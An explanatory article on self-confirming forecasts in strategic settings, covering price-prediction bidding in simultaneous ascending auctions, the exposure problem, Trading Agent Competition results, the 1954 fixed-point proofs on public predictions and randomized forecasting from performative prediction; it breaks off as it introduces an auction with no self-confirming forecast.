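# Self-referential prediction of strategic outcomes: forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

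## Forecasting a price that your own bids help to set

A forecast is self-referential when the outcome depends on what people do once they have the forecast. Forecasts of traffic and prices are often self-referential. For example, drivers who expect a jam on one road take another and cause a jam there instead. Weather forecasts are different because people's reactions to them don't change the weather. Forecasting is most difficult among strategic players, meaning people, firms or programs whose best choice depends on what the others choose. Each player has a reason to forecast the others' choices and then acts on its forecast.

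Economists have studied this problem particularly in auctions, where explicit rules make it possible to trace how a bid becomes a price. In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2020) remarks that the most celebrated theorems of economics assume exactly correct expectations about future prices and other people's strategies, which he counts among their "deeply unrealistic assumptions". Real bidders need some source for their expectations, and their resulting bids help determine whether those expectations come true.

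### Two auction formats

A simultaneous ascending auction sells several goods in separate auctions that run at the same time. Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed the format to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, which introduced it in 1994 to sell rights to radio spectrum. *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux, 2023) lists Portugal, Germany, Italy and the UK among the countries that have since used it for 5G licences.

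*Bidding Strategies for Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (Wellman, Osepayshvili and colleagues, 2008) sets out a generic version of the rules. Each good has a bid price, which is the highest bid so far, or zero if nobody has bid. The ask price is the bid price plus a fixed increment, and a new bid must at least meet it. In each round, bidders simultaneously submit binding bids on as many goods as they like. The auctioneer accepts the highest bid on each good, breaking ties at random, and announces the new bid prices and provisional winners. All the auctions stay open until a round passes without a new bid on any good, so a bidder who is outbid on one good can turn to another. The auctions then close together, and each provisional winner pays the closing price, which is the final bid price of its good.

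Actual sales add further rules, such as limits on how many goods a bidder may pursue late in the auction if it pursued few early on. Some also change the mechanics. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) proposed a similar format for the AWS-3 band, in which a clock price for each licence rises from round to round and the sale ends when demand no longer exceeds supply for any licence. The sale took place in June 2026. Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum* reports 17 qualified bidders, 22 rounds, and proceeds above what the FCC had expected.

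*Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald, 2012) describes the other format, the one-shot sealed-bid auction. Each good again has its own auction, but every bidder submits just one bid per good before a deadline, without seeing the other bids, and learns all the results at once. The highest bidder for each good wins and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

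When only one good is for sale, a bidder who knows what it is worth to them often does not need a forecast. In a second-price auction, the bidder does best to bid exactly that value, whatever the others do, because the bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Similarly, in an ascending auction for one good, the bidder stays in until the price reaches that value. Forecasts become useful when several goods are for sale and the value of one depends on whether the bidder also gets another.

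### Bundles and the risk of winning half of one

Write v(X) for the value to a bidder of a bundle of goods X. The bidder's surplus is that value less the closing prices of the goods in the bundle:

surplus = v(X) − (sum of the closing prices of the goods in X)

Goods are complements when they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, as with two connecting flights that make up one journey. Substitutes can replace one another, like two airlines' flights on the same route. Economists use a stricter test for substitutes, which requires that a rise in the price of one good never reduce the bidder's demand for the others. In the extreme cases, perfect complements are worthless without each other, and a second perfect substitute adds nothing for a bidder who already has one.

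Complements create the exposure problem. A bidder that wants a pair has to bid on each half in a separate auction and cannot make one bid conditional on the other. If it wins only one half, it pays for something it may have no use for. Substitutes carry a similar risk in sealed-bid auctions, where a bidder that wants one good and bids on two may win both. In the ascending format, that bidder can protect itself by never holding more goods than it wants at current prices, but a bidder for complements has no such protection.

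An auctioneer could remove the problem by accepting bids on whole bundles. That requires a single authority over all the markets involved, and Wellman and colleagues point out that there often isn't one.

The usual game-theoretic standard for how a bidder should act is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. When players do not know each other's values, the standard is Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as it can on average over the values the others might have. Finding an equilibrium of a realistic ascending auction by direct analysis seems infeasible. Italy's 5G sale in 2018 had 12 licences, five companies and 171 rounds. Pacaud and colleagues calculate that a simplified model of it, with no limits on activity or budgets, has at least 10^2470 possible courses of play.

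A forecast of closing prices can simplify a bidder's decision. If a bidder knew the closing prices and its own bids didn't affect them, it would only have to find the bundle with the largest surplus at those prices and bid on that. Better information can help a bidder predict the prices, but the bids of any bidder large enough to matter in the auction will also change them.

### Two bidders and two goods

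Pacaud and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong. It has two goods, a bid increment of 1, and two bidders who know each other's values.

| | Good 1 alone | Good 2 alone | Both goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to bidder 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Value to bidder 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Bidder 1 wants either good and has no use for a second. Bidder 2 needs the pair.

Suppose first that both bidders expect prices of zero, which amounts to bidding without a forecast. Bidder 2 bids on both goods and bidder 1 bids on one. Whenever bidder 2 outbids it, bidder 1 switches to whichever good is now cheaper, and bidder 2 has to win that one back. Prices climb until bidder 1 would have to pay 12, at which point it gains nothing by winning and stops. Bidder 2 ends up paying 22 (11 and 11) or 23 (12 and 11) for a pair worth 20, depending on who won the random tie in the opening round.

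Bidder 2 carries on past 20 because each step makes sense by itself. At one point it holds good 1 at a price of 11 while bidder 1 holds good 2 at 10. If bidder 2 stops there, it pays 11 for a good that is useless on its own, but if it bids 11 on good 2 and wins, it pays 22 for the pair and loses only 2. It keeps bidding because the rule in this example treats the price of a good already held as money spent. Under the plain bidding rule in Wellman and colleagues' 2008 article, a bidder counts that price afresh in each round. Bidder 2 would then give up when the total reached 19 or 20, leaving it with one useless good and a loss of 9 or 10. Both rules leave it exposed to a loss, and it would have done better not to bid at all.

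Now suppose that both bidders forecast a price of 10 for each good. Bidder 2 expects no surplus from buying the pair for 20, so it stays out. Bidder 1 still expects to gain 2 and places the minimum bid on good 1. No one bids against it, and the auction closes at prices of 1 and 0, for a total of 1 instead of the forecast 20. Bidder 2 would have wanted the pair if it had known that the prices would be so low.

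The table gives the average closing prices, over the random tie, for several forecasts that both bidders share.

| Forecast for goods 1 and 2 | Forecast total | Bidder 2 | Average closing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | competes | 11.5 and 11 |
| 9 and 9 | 18 | competes | 11.5 and 11 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | stays out | 1 and 0 |
| 11.5 and 11 | 22.5 | stays out | 0 and 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | competes | 11.5 and 11 |

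The last two rows form a loop. If bidders remember closing prices of 11.5 and 11 and forecast the same again, the prices come out at 0 and 1. If they then forecast 0 and 1, the prices return to 11.5 and 11. Forecasts in between are also wrong, because bidder 2 enters and drives prices up to 11.5 and 11 whenever the forecast total is below 20, and otherwise stays out, which leaves them at 0 and 1.

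The auction has a Nash equilibrium, but the two bidders don't reach it by bidding without a forecast, since bidder 2 then loses money and would gain by staying out. In the equilibrium, bidder 2 stays out and bidder 1 follows a policy of bidding on the cheaper good up to a price of 11. Bidder 1 gets a good for 1, the least it could pay. Bidder 2 has no reason to enter, because winning the pair against that policy would cost at least 22. The auction closes at prices of 1 and 0, at which the pair looks like a bargain. Bidder 2 is still right to stay out, because its bids would raise the prices, and a forecast of closing prices doesn't include that effect.

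### The forecast map and the self-confirming forecast

The forecast map is the function that takes a forecast and returns the outcome when players act on it. In the auction above, it takes a pair of forecast prices p and returns the average closing prices f(p) when both bidders act on p. The table lists five of its values. Pacaud and colleagues work out the whole map for forecasts of up to 11.5 per good. In that range there are only two cases, since bidder 2 competes if the forecast total is below 20 and stays out otherwise. In each case, the outcome also depends on which good has the lower forecast, because bidder 1 starts with that one.

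A self-confirming forecast is one that the forecast map returns unchanged:

f(p) = p

Wellman and colleagues (2008) define a self-confirming price forecast as one that equals the expected closing prices when all bidders use it. In mathematical terms, such a forecast is a fixed point. Only the forecast made before the auction has to meet this condition. Bidders may revise their forecasts during the auction, and the revised forecasts need not be accurate. Osepayshvili, Wellman and colleagues (2005) put forward an early version of the idea in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions*.

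A self-confirming forecast exists, for example, when a single good is worth 12 to one bidder and 20 to the other. Neither needs a forecast, so both ignore it, and the closing price is equally likely to be 11 or 12. The average price is 11.5 whatever the forecast, so a forecast of 11.5 confirms itself. In the two-good example, no forecast confirms itself, and Wellman and colleagues prove the same for an auction of that form.

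A change in the bidders' values, the auction rules, or how bidders turn forecasts into bids can change the forecast map and its fixed points. The map also assumes that all bidders act on the same forecast. A self-confirming forecast is accurate under that assumption, but acting on it may still be unwise for an individual bidder.

### Three ways a forecast changes the price

The map combines several effects that are worth separating, because a bidder can do different things about each.

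The most direct way a forecaster affects the price is through its own bids. This is called the own price effect. For example, a bidder that already holds one of several identical goods may drive up that good's price by bidding on another. The second good then adds more to the bidder's total cost than its own price.

Rivals also respond to those bids. Bidder 2 would buy the pair for 2 if it were alone in the auction. The price climbs to 22 because bidder 1 moves to the cheaper good each time it loses one. A response can also be a deliberate threat. Wellman and colleagues note that ascending auctions allow a bidder to adopt the policy "if you raise the price on my good I will raise it on yours", which may persuade the others to hold back.

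Finally, rivals may hold the same forecast, which changes the outcome even if no bidder reacts to another's bids. Suppose both bidders in the example come to believe that each good will close at 12. Neither expects any surplus, so neither bids, and both goods go unsold at a price of 0. If only bidder 1 believed it and bidder 2 expected prices of zero, bidder 2 would take the pair for 2 and gain 18. If only bidder 2 believed it, bidder 1 would get a good for 1. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing both the forecast and who is acting on it. This effect persists as the market grows, because although one small bidder among thousands hardly moves a price, thousands with the same forecast can move it substantially.

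The auction format determines which of these effects are present. All three can operate in an ascending auction. In a one-shot sealed-bid auction, rivals cannot respond to bids they have not seen. If it is second-price, the bidder's own bid affects which goods it wins but not what it pays for them, whereas in a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. Wellman and colleagues (2012) observe that in either sealed-bid format, what a bidder wins and pays depends only on its own bids and the highest rival bid for each good. The bidder can therefore forecast those rival bids instead of closing prices, and its own bids do not affect them, although the rivals' forecasts still do.

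## Turning a price forecast into bids

In price-prediction bidding, a bidder uses a forecast of closing prices only to choose which goods to go after, and keeps its bids as low as the rules allow. If it instead bid the forecast price on every good it wanted, it would often pay more than it had to in an ascending auction. MacKie-Mason, Osepayshvili and colleagues proposed the method in *Price Prediction Strategies for Market-Based Scheduling* (2004), and Osepayshvili and Wellman extended it to forecasts that give a probability for each possible price.

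### The bidding rule

The bidder enters the auction with a forecast price π for each good. Write β for the good's current bid price, and let the bid increment be 1. In each round, the bidder works out a price for every good:

price of a good it holds = max(π, β)

price of any other good = max(π, β + 1)

The bidder calculates the surplus of every bundle at these prices and picks the bundle with the largest surplus, choosing the smaller bundle in a tie. It then bids the ask price, β + 1, on each good in that bundle for which it is not already the provisional winner. If no bundle offers a positive surplus, it places no bids.

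Suppose a bidder forecasts that a good will close at 10, and a rival has the current high bid of 3. The bidder assumes a price of 10 when choosing a bundle but bids only 4 for the good. If a rival's high bid later reaches 10, the bidder raises its forecast to 11. It never lowers the forecast, because the current high bid rules out only closing prices below it.

Straightforward bidding is the same rule with a forecast of zero for every good. The maximum is then always the current price, so the bidder bids on whichever bundle looks best at current prices. This works well for a bidder that wants only one good, because it would not want to change its bids even after seeing what everyone else did. Wellman and colleagues therefore have such bidders ignore the forecast, whereas both bidders followed it in the earlier two-good example. Straightforward bidding is also an equilibrium if every bidder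 values a bundle at the sum of its parts, but it can perform poorly when goods are complements.

### A bidder that needs three goods

Osepayshvili and Wellman illustrate the trouble with three goods and three bidders.

| | Good 1 alone | Good 2 alone | Good 3 alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Value to bidder 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Value to bidder 3 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

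Bidder 1 needs all three goods, and the other two bidders want one each. If all three bid straightforwardly, the auction can close at prices of 7, 5 and 4, with good 1 going to bidder 3, good 2 to bidder 1 and good 3 to bidder 2. Bidder 1 stops there because the full set, worth 15 to it, would now cost 18 (8, 5 and 5), so it pays 5 for a single good it cannot use. Random tie-breaks can lead to other outcomes, but bidder 1 loses money in all of them if it bids at all.

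If bidder 1 had forecast a total price of at least 16, it would have stayed out and lost nothing. (A forecast of 15 would also have been enough, given how the rule breaks ties.) Only bidders 2 and 3 would then have bid, and straightforward bidding would have taken the prices to 3, 1 and 0, so the set that bidder 1 expected to cost 16 would have closed at a total of 4.

### When the rule is optimal

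Wellman and colleagues note that the rule is optimal if the bidder knows all the closing prices and its bidding strategy does not affect them.

A forecast that is right on average does not meet the first condition. Suppose a pair of goods worth 15 closes at a total of 8 half the time and 20 the other half. The average is 14, so the bidder enters, although it would do better to stay out whenever the total will be 20.

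The three-good example violates the second condition. A forecast of 7, 5 and 4 can be correct if bidder 1 bids, but it is wrong if bidder 1 does not. Bidder 1 is still right not to bid, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a good decision. They are also more demanding than self-confirmation, which does not restrict how far prices vary around their average or how they would change if one bidder acted differently.

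If the forecast is too low, the bidder enters auctions it should avoid. Once current prices pass the forecast, it behaves exactly like a straightforward bidder, which corrects the error, but by then it may hold part of a bundle that it can no longer afford to complete. If the forecast is too high, the bidder may give up early or never start, and nothing in the rule corrects the mistake. It misses a bargain but doesn't pay for goods it cannot use.

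### Sunk costs and forecasts with probabilities

Straightforward bidders also make the mistake of counting the full bid price of a good they are currently winning, as if they could still avoid paying it by dropping out. Unless someone outbids them, they will pay that price whatever they do next, so it is a sunk cost and should not affect whether they keep bidding.

A simple remedy is to count held goods as free, as bidder 2 did in the two-good example. MacKie-Mason and colleagues show that this can help or hurt depending on the rivals. They use the same three-good example, except that bidder 2 values good 3 at 4. With only bidders 1 and 2 in the auction, bidder 1 can end up holding goods 2 and 3 at prices of 5 and 3, for a loss of 8. If it ignores those sunk costs and bids 8 for good 1, it completes the set for 16 and loses only 1. With bidder 3 also present, straightforward bidding can leave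 bidder 1 with a single good at 3. If it treats that 3 as sunk and keeps bidding, it may have to pay 23 for the set, losing 8 instead of 3.

How much of the price to treat as sunk should therefore depend on how likely a rival is to outbid the bidder. A forecast that gives probabilities can supply that number. As the bid price rises, the bidder discards the closing prices that are no longer possible and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they still add up to 1. It then calculates an expected incremental price for each good, meaning the amount it expects to add to its bill by pursuing that good from now on. With p for the closing price, the formulas are:

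good it does not hold: Δ = E[p | p ≥ β + 1]

good it holds: Δ = Pr(p > β | p ≥ β) × E[p | p ≥ β + 2]

The first formula is the average of the closing prices at which the bidder could still win. In the second, a held good adds no cost unless a rival outbids the bidder. The rival would bid β + 1, so the bidder would have to bid at least β + 2 in response.

Take a good with four possible closing prices, and suppose that its bid price has reached 5.

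| Closing price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the auction | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability once the bid price is 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A bidder that does not hold the good can win it only at 6 or more. The remaining prices, 6 and 8, are equally likely, so the expected incremental price is 7. A bidder that holds the good has a 0.25 chance of being outbid. It would then have to pay at least 7, and the only possible price in that range is 8, so the expected incremental price is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

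Suppose a bidder needs two such goods, worth 11 as a pair, and holds one at a price of 5 while a rival holds the other, also at 5. The bidder puts the cost of the pair at 2 + 7 = 9, so it bids 6 on the missing good. If the auction closes there, it pays 11 and breaks even. A straightforward bidder would put the cost at 5 + 6 = 11, see no gain and stop, which would cost it 5 if nobody outbid it on the good it holds. A bidder that held neither good would put the cost at 14 and rightly drop out, since it has not committed to paying for either one.

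The formulas treat the prices of different goods as independent, although they usually are not. For example, a rival that needs two goods may push up both prices or neither. Wellman and colleagues accept this inaccuracy for simplicity.

### Where the forecast comes from

The rule works with any forecast, and several common kinds ignore the effect that forecasts have on prices.

One price forecast is the average of closing prices in earlier auctions. A bidder that relies on it assumes that its rivals want much the same things as past bidders did and bid in the same way. The assumption fails if the rivals have changed their methods, for instance by starting to use the same averages.

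A bidder with no price history can simulate one if it has some idea of the other bidders' likely values. It draws values for all the bidders at random, simulates an auction in which everyone bids straightforwardly, and repeats this many times. It then uses the average closing prices as its forecast. The method assumes that no rival uses a forecast.

A third approach is to calculate market-clearing prices, using a procedure that economists call tâtonnement. The bidder starts from arbitrary prices, works out which bundle each participant would want at those prices, and adjusts the price of each good:

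new price = old price + α × (number of bidders who want the good − 1)

If α is 0.5, the price rises by 1 when three bidders want the good, stays the same when one does, and falls by 0.5 when nobody does. α shrinks over time, so the steps get smaller. Since the bidder doesn't know the others' values, it can either average the clearing prices over many random draws of those values or find the prices that clear average demand. The calculation assumes that all bidders take prices as given and ask for everything they want at those prices, so no one reduces their demand to keep prices low. Market-clearing prices do not always exist, so Wellman and colleagues use the prices the procedure has reached after a fixed number of steps.

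MacKie-Mason and colleagues tested such forecasts in simulated auctions of five time slots on a shared machine. Each of five bidders had a job that needed between one and five slots and was worth up to 50, but less the later it finished. The table gives the results when all five bidders used the same forecast, with prices summed over the five slots.

| Forecast | Forecast total | Average closing total | Average surplus per bidder |
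|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (straightforward bidding) | 0 | 39.6 | 1.35 |
| Prices from simulated straightforward bidding | 39.6 | 24.6 | 4.15 |
| Prices that clear average demand | 42.0 | 17.6 | 5.24 |
| Average of market-clearing prices | 49.9 | 10.3 | 5.80 |

Every forecast is badly wrong once everyone uses it. For example, a forecast based on the prices from straightforward bidding is correct only as long as nobody acts on it. Higher forecasts make bidders stay away more often, which lowers the actual prices.

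Bidders who use the simulated prices profit from the error, earning about three times as much as straightforward bidders. Nearly all of the gain comes from the decision whether to take part. When MacKie-Mason and colleagues had bidders use the forecast only for that decision and choose their bundles at current prices, the bidders still earned an average of 4.07. Most of the extra money comes from the seller, who no longer gets paid for slots that are useless to the buyer. The value of the completed jobs hardly changes, falling from 87% of the best possible to 86%.

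Higher forecasts reduce the total value of completed jobs. When bidders use the average of market-clearing prices as their forecast, that value falls to 74% of the best possible. The bidders do very well when they all share this overestimate, but it is not an equilibrium, so at least one of them could earn more by switching to a different forecast.

Forecasts of this kind can also leave goods unsold. Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux (2024), in *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with incomplete information*, simulated auctions with three bidders, nine goods, limited budgets and limits on late activity. When all three bidders forecast the prices that clear average demand, only 61% of the goods sold. They propose a tree search instead, in which the bidder simulates many possible continuations of the auction before each bid. When all three bidders used one version of the search,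 every good sold and their average surplus was 25% higher. The search did better than price-prediction bidding in every comparison, but it still needs a forecast of closing prices to select the bids worth examining and to play out the rest of each simulated auction.

### Evidence from the Trading Agent Competition

The most detailed evidence on the accuracy of such forecasts comes from the Trading Agent Competition, an annual tournament for bidding programs that began in 2000. In each game, eight programs acted as travel agents, each buying flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets for eight clients. The two hotels each had 16 rooms per night and sold them in ascending auctions. Flight prices tended to rise during the game, so programs had good reason to commit to travel dates before they knew what the hotels would cost.

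Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition*, asked the teams in the 2002 tournament how their programs had forecast hotel prices at the start of each game, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices in 60 semi-final and final games. Of the thirteen programs that made explicit forecasts, most averaged prices from earlier games, and two, ATTac and kavayaH, used machine learning. Walverine, the researchers' own program, calculated market-clearing prices from the game's flight prices, its own clients' preferences and the published probabilities of other clients' preferences, without using past hotel prices.

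To measure the effect of forecast errors, Wellman and colleagues compared the best trip for a client at the forecast prices with the best trip at the actual prices. The difference in surplus, averaged over all the clients a program might get, is the value of a perfect forecast, so a lower value means the program's own forecast was better. Walverine's value was 38.0 per client. A version of ATTac trained on the previous year's games did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Both beat the best fixed forecast that could have been chosen with hindsight.

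Their advantage came largely from using flight prices. Cheap flights on a given day attract travellers and so raise hotel prices on the following nights. When the researchers ran Walverine without using that game's flight prices, its figure rose from 38.0 to 47.9. A historical average misses such differences between games, which were large. The first night in the cheaper hotel had a mean price of 68 but a median of 9.

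Better forecasts also led to better results, at least under controlled conditions. In trial games between versions of Walverine, an improvement of 1 in the per-client figure was associated with 9 to 12 more points, roughly what one would expect with eight clients. In the tournament, forecast accuracy explained little of the variation in scores because the programs differed in many other ways.

Forecasting probabilities instead of single prices improved bidding less than one might expect. The teams behind ATTac, RoxyBot and Walverine all ran experiments in which programs that bid on average prices did at least as well as programs that bid on the full distribution of possible prices. Wellman and colleagues suspect that the calculations were at fault for assuming that a program would know the actual prices by the time it made its later decisions. RoxyBot won the 2006 tournament with a method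 that weighs many price scenarios at once, but by only 0.22 points in about 4,000.

Few of the 2002 forecasts allowed for a program's own effect on prices. The program from the Swedish Institute of Computer Science was an exception, raising its price forecast by 15% or 25% for each further room it wanted on the same night. *RoxyBot-06* (Greenwald, Lee and Naroditskiy, 2014) explicitly leaves such effects out, treating the other programs' strategies as fixed and assuming that forecast prices capture everything relevant about them.

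The accuracy of market-clearing forecasts depended on which programs were playing. Greenwald and colleagues compared the actual hotel prices in the finals from 2002 to 2006 with market-clearing prices calculated from the clients' true preferences. The match got worse in 2003, improved in the next two years and got worse again in 2006. The researchers point to the changing pool of programs, and to many teams turning their attention to a new supply-chain game in 2003. Mistaken guesses about the clients cannot explain the changes, because the calculation involved no guessing about them.

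## When a self-confirming forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible. A forecaster can correct a forecast for people's reaction to it, but people then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Morgenstern's example was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes travels to Dover, Moriarty may be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too and wait at the earlier station, which would make Dover the safer choice.

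In a 1935 article, Morgenstern criticised general equilibrium theory, which describes an economy where all markets balance at once, for assuming that people foresee the future perfectly. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), which translates parts of the article, calls perfect foresight the precursor of rational expectations, the standard assumption in macroeconomics that people make the best forecasts their information allows.

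### The proofs of 1954

Two replies to Morgenstern's doubt appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a single commodity, where suppliers act on the price they expect and a published forecast influences that expectation. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or the likely loser (an underdog effect). Both articles proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

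A simple election with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 60% of voters support a candidate, but some of them switch to the rival when a published forecast favours the candidate. Write p for the forecast share of the vote:

result = 0.6 − 0.4p

Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no forecast were published, and publishing a forecast of p reduces that share by 0.4p. Publishing 60% would lower the result to 36%, and publishing 36% would produce 45.6%. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p is 3/7, or about 42.9%. Publishing that figure produces the predicted result, but it also makes the candidate lose an election they would otherwise have won.

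Now suppose that voters care only about who is ahead in the forecast. The candidate gets 60% of the vote if the forecast is below 50%, and 40% otherwise. No forecast is correct, because 60% and 40% are the only possible results and publishing either one produces the other.

A correct forecast exists again if the voters who switch do so at different forecast levels. Suppose these voters make up 20% of the electorate and their switching points are spread evenly over forecasts from 40% to 60%. For a forecast p in that range, the result is 1 − p, so a forecast of 50% confirms itself.

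Even when a self-confirming forecast exists, a forecaster who keeps correcting the last forecast may never find it. For example, if publishing 45% produces 55% and publishing 55% produces 45%, the corrections will alternate between the two. Roger Buck had read Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem as a claim that the forecaster would eventually reach a correct forecast through such corrections if the series converged. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that this was a tempting mistake. Their theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, whether or not a series of corrections leads to it.

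### Brouwer's theorem in plain words

Both proofs rest on a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911. *An essay on the history of DSGE models* (2024) states that a continuous function from a nonempty, compact and convex set into itself has at least one fixed point, provided the set is finite-dimensional. A compact set has finite size and includes its edges. In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. Vote shares from 0 to 1 form such a set, as do the possible prices of two goods between 0 and 50, which fill a square.

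When the forecast is a single number, a graph shows the reason. The horizontal axis is the forecast and the vertical axis is the result, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast is correct wherever the curve of results meets the diagonal, the line on which forecast and result are equal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no result is above 1. A curve without breaks must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. If the curve has a jump, it can pass from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it, as in the election where voters care only about who is ahead.

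Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a self-confirming forecast to exist. If that election had a bandwagon effect instead, with a result of 40% after any forecast below 50% and 60% after any other forecast, the curve would still jump, but forecasts of 40% and 60% would both confirm themselves. The theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point.

### How much the forecaster has to know

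Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in forecasting social events is private prediction, working out what would happen if the forecaster kept quiet. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that a public forecaster must also know the whole forecast map, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast.

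If only half as many voters react to the forecast in the first election, the result is 0.6 − 0.2p and the correct forecast is 50%. A forecaster who knows exactly how people would vote without a forecast, but overestimates their reaction and publishes 42.9%, will wrongly predict a loss for the candidate, who will win with 51.4%.

Uncertainty about the reaction can also make it sensible to publish a forecast that is wrong on average. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who minimises squared error. If the forecaster knows exactly how people will react, the best forecast fully corrects for the reaction and is unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best forecast is generally biased, because a different figure may provoke a less variable reaction.

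Palacio-Vera's own model has "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after an error. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, the group settles into a stable pattern. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility, because a forecast that people fully believe can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible.

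Another objection is that people's choices are not continuous. John D. Barrow argued in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices", which would invalidate Simon's proof. A reviewer of Barrow's book *Impossibility* had dismissed the point as irrelevant.

Barrow is right about the mathematics, but in a large electorate the gap between forecast and result is tiny. Suppose the first election has 1,000 voters and the result is rounded to a whole vote. A forecast of 428 votes produces 429, and a forecast of 429 produces 428. No whole-number forecast confirms itself, but these two are each off by only one vote. The objection is more serious when a single decision can greatly change the outcome. Holmes has only two stations to choose from, and in a small auction one bidder's decision to enter can raise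 the total price from 1 to more than 20.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. This is true even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, and even though the forecast has to be correct only in a statistical sense.

### Choosing a forecast at random

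A forecaster who chooses between forecasts at random does not need the forecast map to be continuous or known in advance. Perdomo (2025) proves this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* for any outcome within fixed bounds. The forecaster only has to publish forecasts and observe the outcomes.

The proof comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that began in 2020 and studies predictive models that change the data they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges some customers more interest because a model predicts that they may default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default. The field's central concept is the distribution map, a more general version of the forecast map. It takes a predictive model and returns the distribution of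 data that results from using the model.

Perdomo gives an example in which choosing a forecast at random helps. If the published probability p of an event is at most 0.5, the true probability is p + 0.01, and if p is higher, the true probability is p − 0.01. No single forecast is correct. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.5 and a number very slightly above it, the event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and just over 49% of the time after the second, so the average forecast matches the average outcome.

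To find such forecasts, the forecaster can keep a record of past errors. For each possible next forecast, the forecaster adds up these errors, giving more weight to those from similar circumstances and similar forecasts. A positive sum means that outcomes have tended to exceed similar forecasts, and a negative sum means that they have tended to fall short. The forecaster then publishes a forecast at which the sum is zero, or publishes 1 if the sum is always positive and 0 if it is always negative. The weights vary smoothly with the forecast, so the sum does too, even if people's reactions change abruptly. After n rounds, the forecaster stops learning and picks one of the n past forecasting rules at random for each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

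Perdomo measures success with a set of tests. With x for what the forecaster knows about a case, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, the forecasts pass if

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε for every test c

where ε is a small tolerance. The simplest test has c equal to 1 everywhere and requires only that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo equates this with the standard of 1954. Further tests can require the forecasts to be right on average within particular groups, or among forecasts of a similar size.

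This is weaker than correctly forecasting a single event. In the election where the result is always 60% or 40%, a forecaster could publish 50% half the time and 49.9% the other half. The average forecast would almost equal the average result, but each forecast would be wrong by about ten percentage points.

Perdomo also shows that forecasts which pass the tests can be as inaccurate as possible. In the coin-toss example, the event happens about half the time with such a forecast, so the average squared error is about 0.25. If the forecaster instead published a probability of 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.01. A forecast of 1 would do equally well. Both forecasts are slightly wrong about the probability, but they make the outcome much easier to predict.

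### Three definitions for auctions

Closing prices depend on the bidders' values, which vary from one auction to the next, so a definition has to specify what the forecast should match. The definition from Wellman and colleagues given earlier uses expected prices. Osepayshvili and Wellman define two others that use probability distributions.

| Type of forecast | What it contains | When it confirms itself |
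|---|---|---|
| Expected prices | One price for each good | The closing price of each good equals its forecast on average |
| Full distribution | A probability for every combination of closing prices | The combinations occur with those probabilities |
| Separate distributions | For each good, a probability for every closing price | Each good's closing prices occur with those probabilities |

The last two differ when prices move together. Suppose two goods always close at the same price, which is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so the pair costs either 4 or 20. A bidder with separate distributions has the right odds for each good but treats the two prices as independent. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of paying 12 for the pair, which never happens. The separate distributions still count as self-confirming if each is correct for its own good.

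### Why some auctions have no self-confirming forecast

Osepayshvili and Wellman prove that some auctions have no self-confirming distribution of either kind, and Wellman and colleagues extend the result to expected prices. Their example is an auction for two goods with two bidders. One wants either good and values it at 20, while the other needs both and values the pair at 30.

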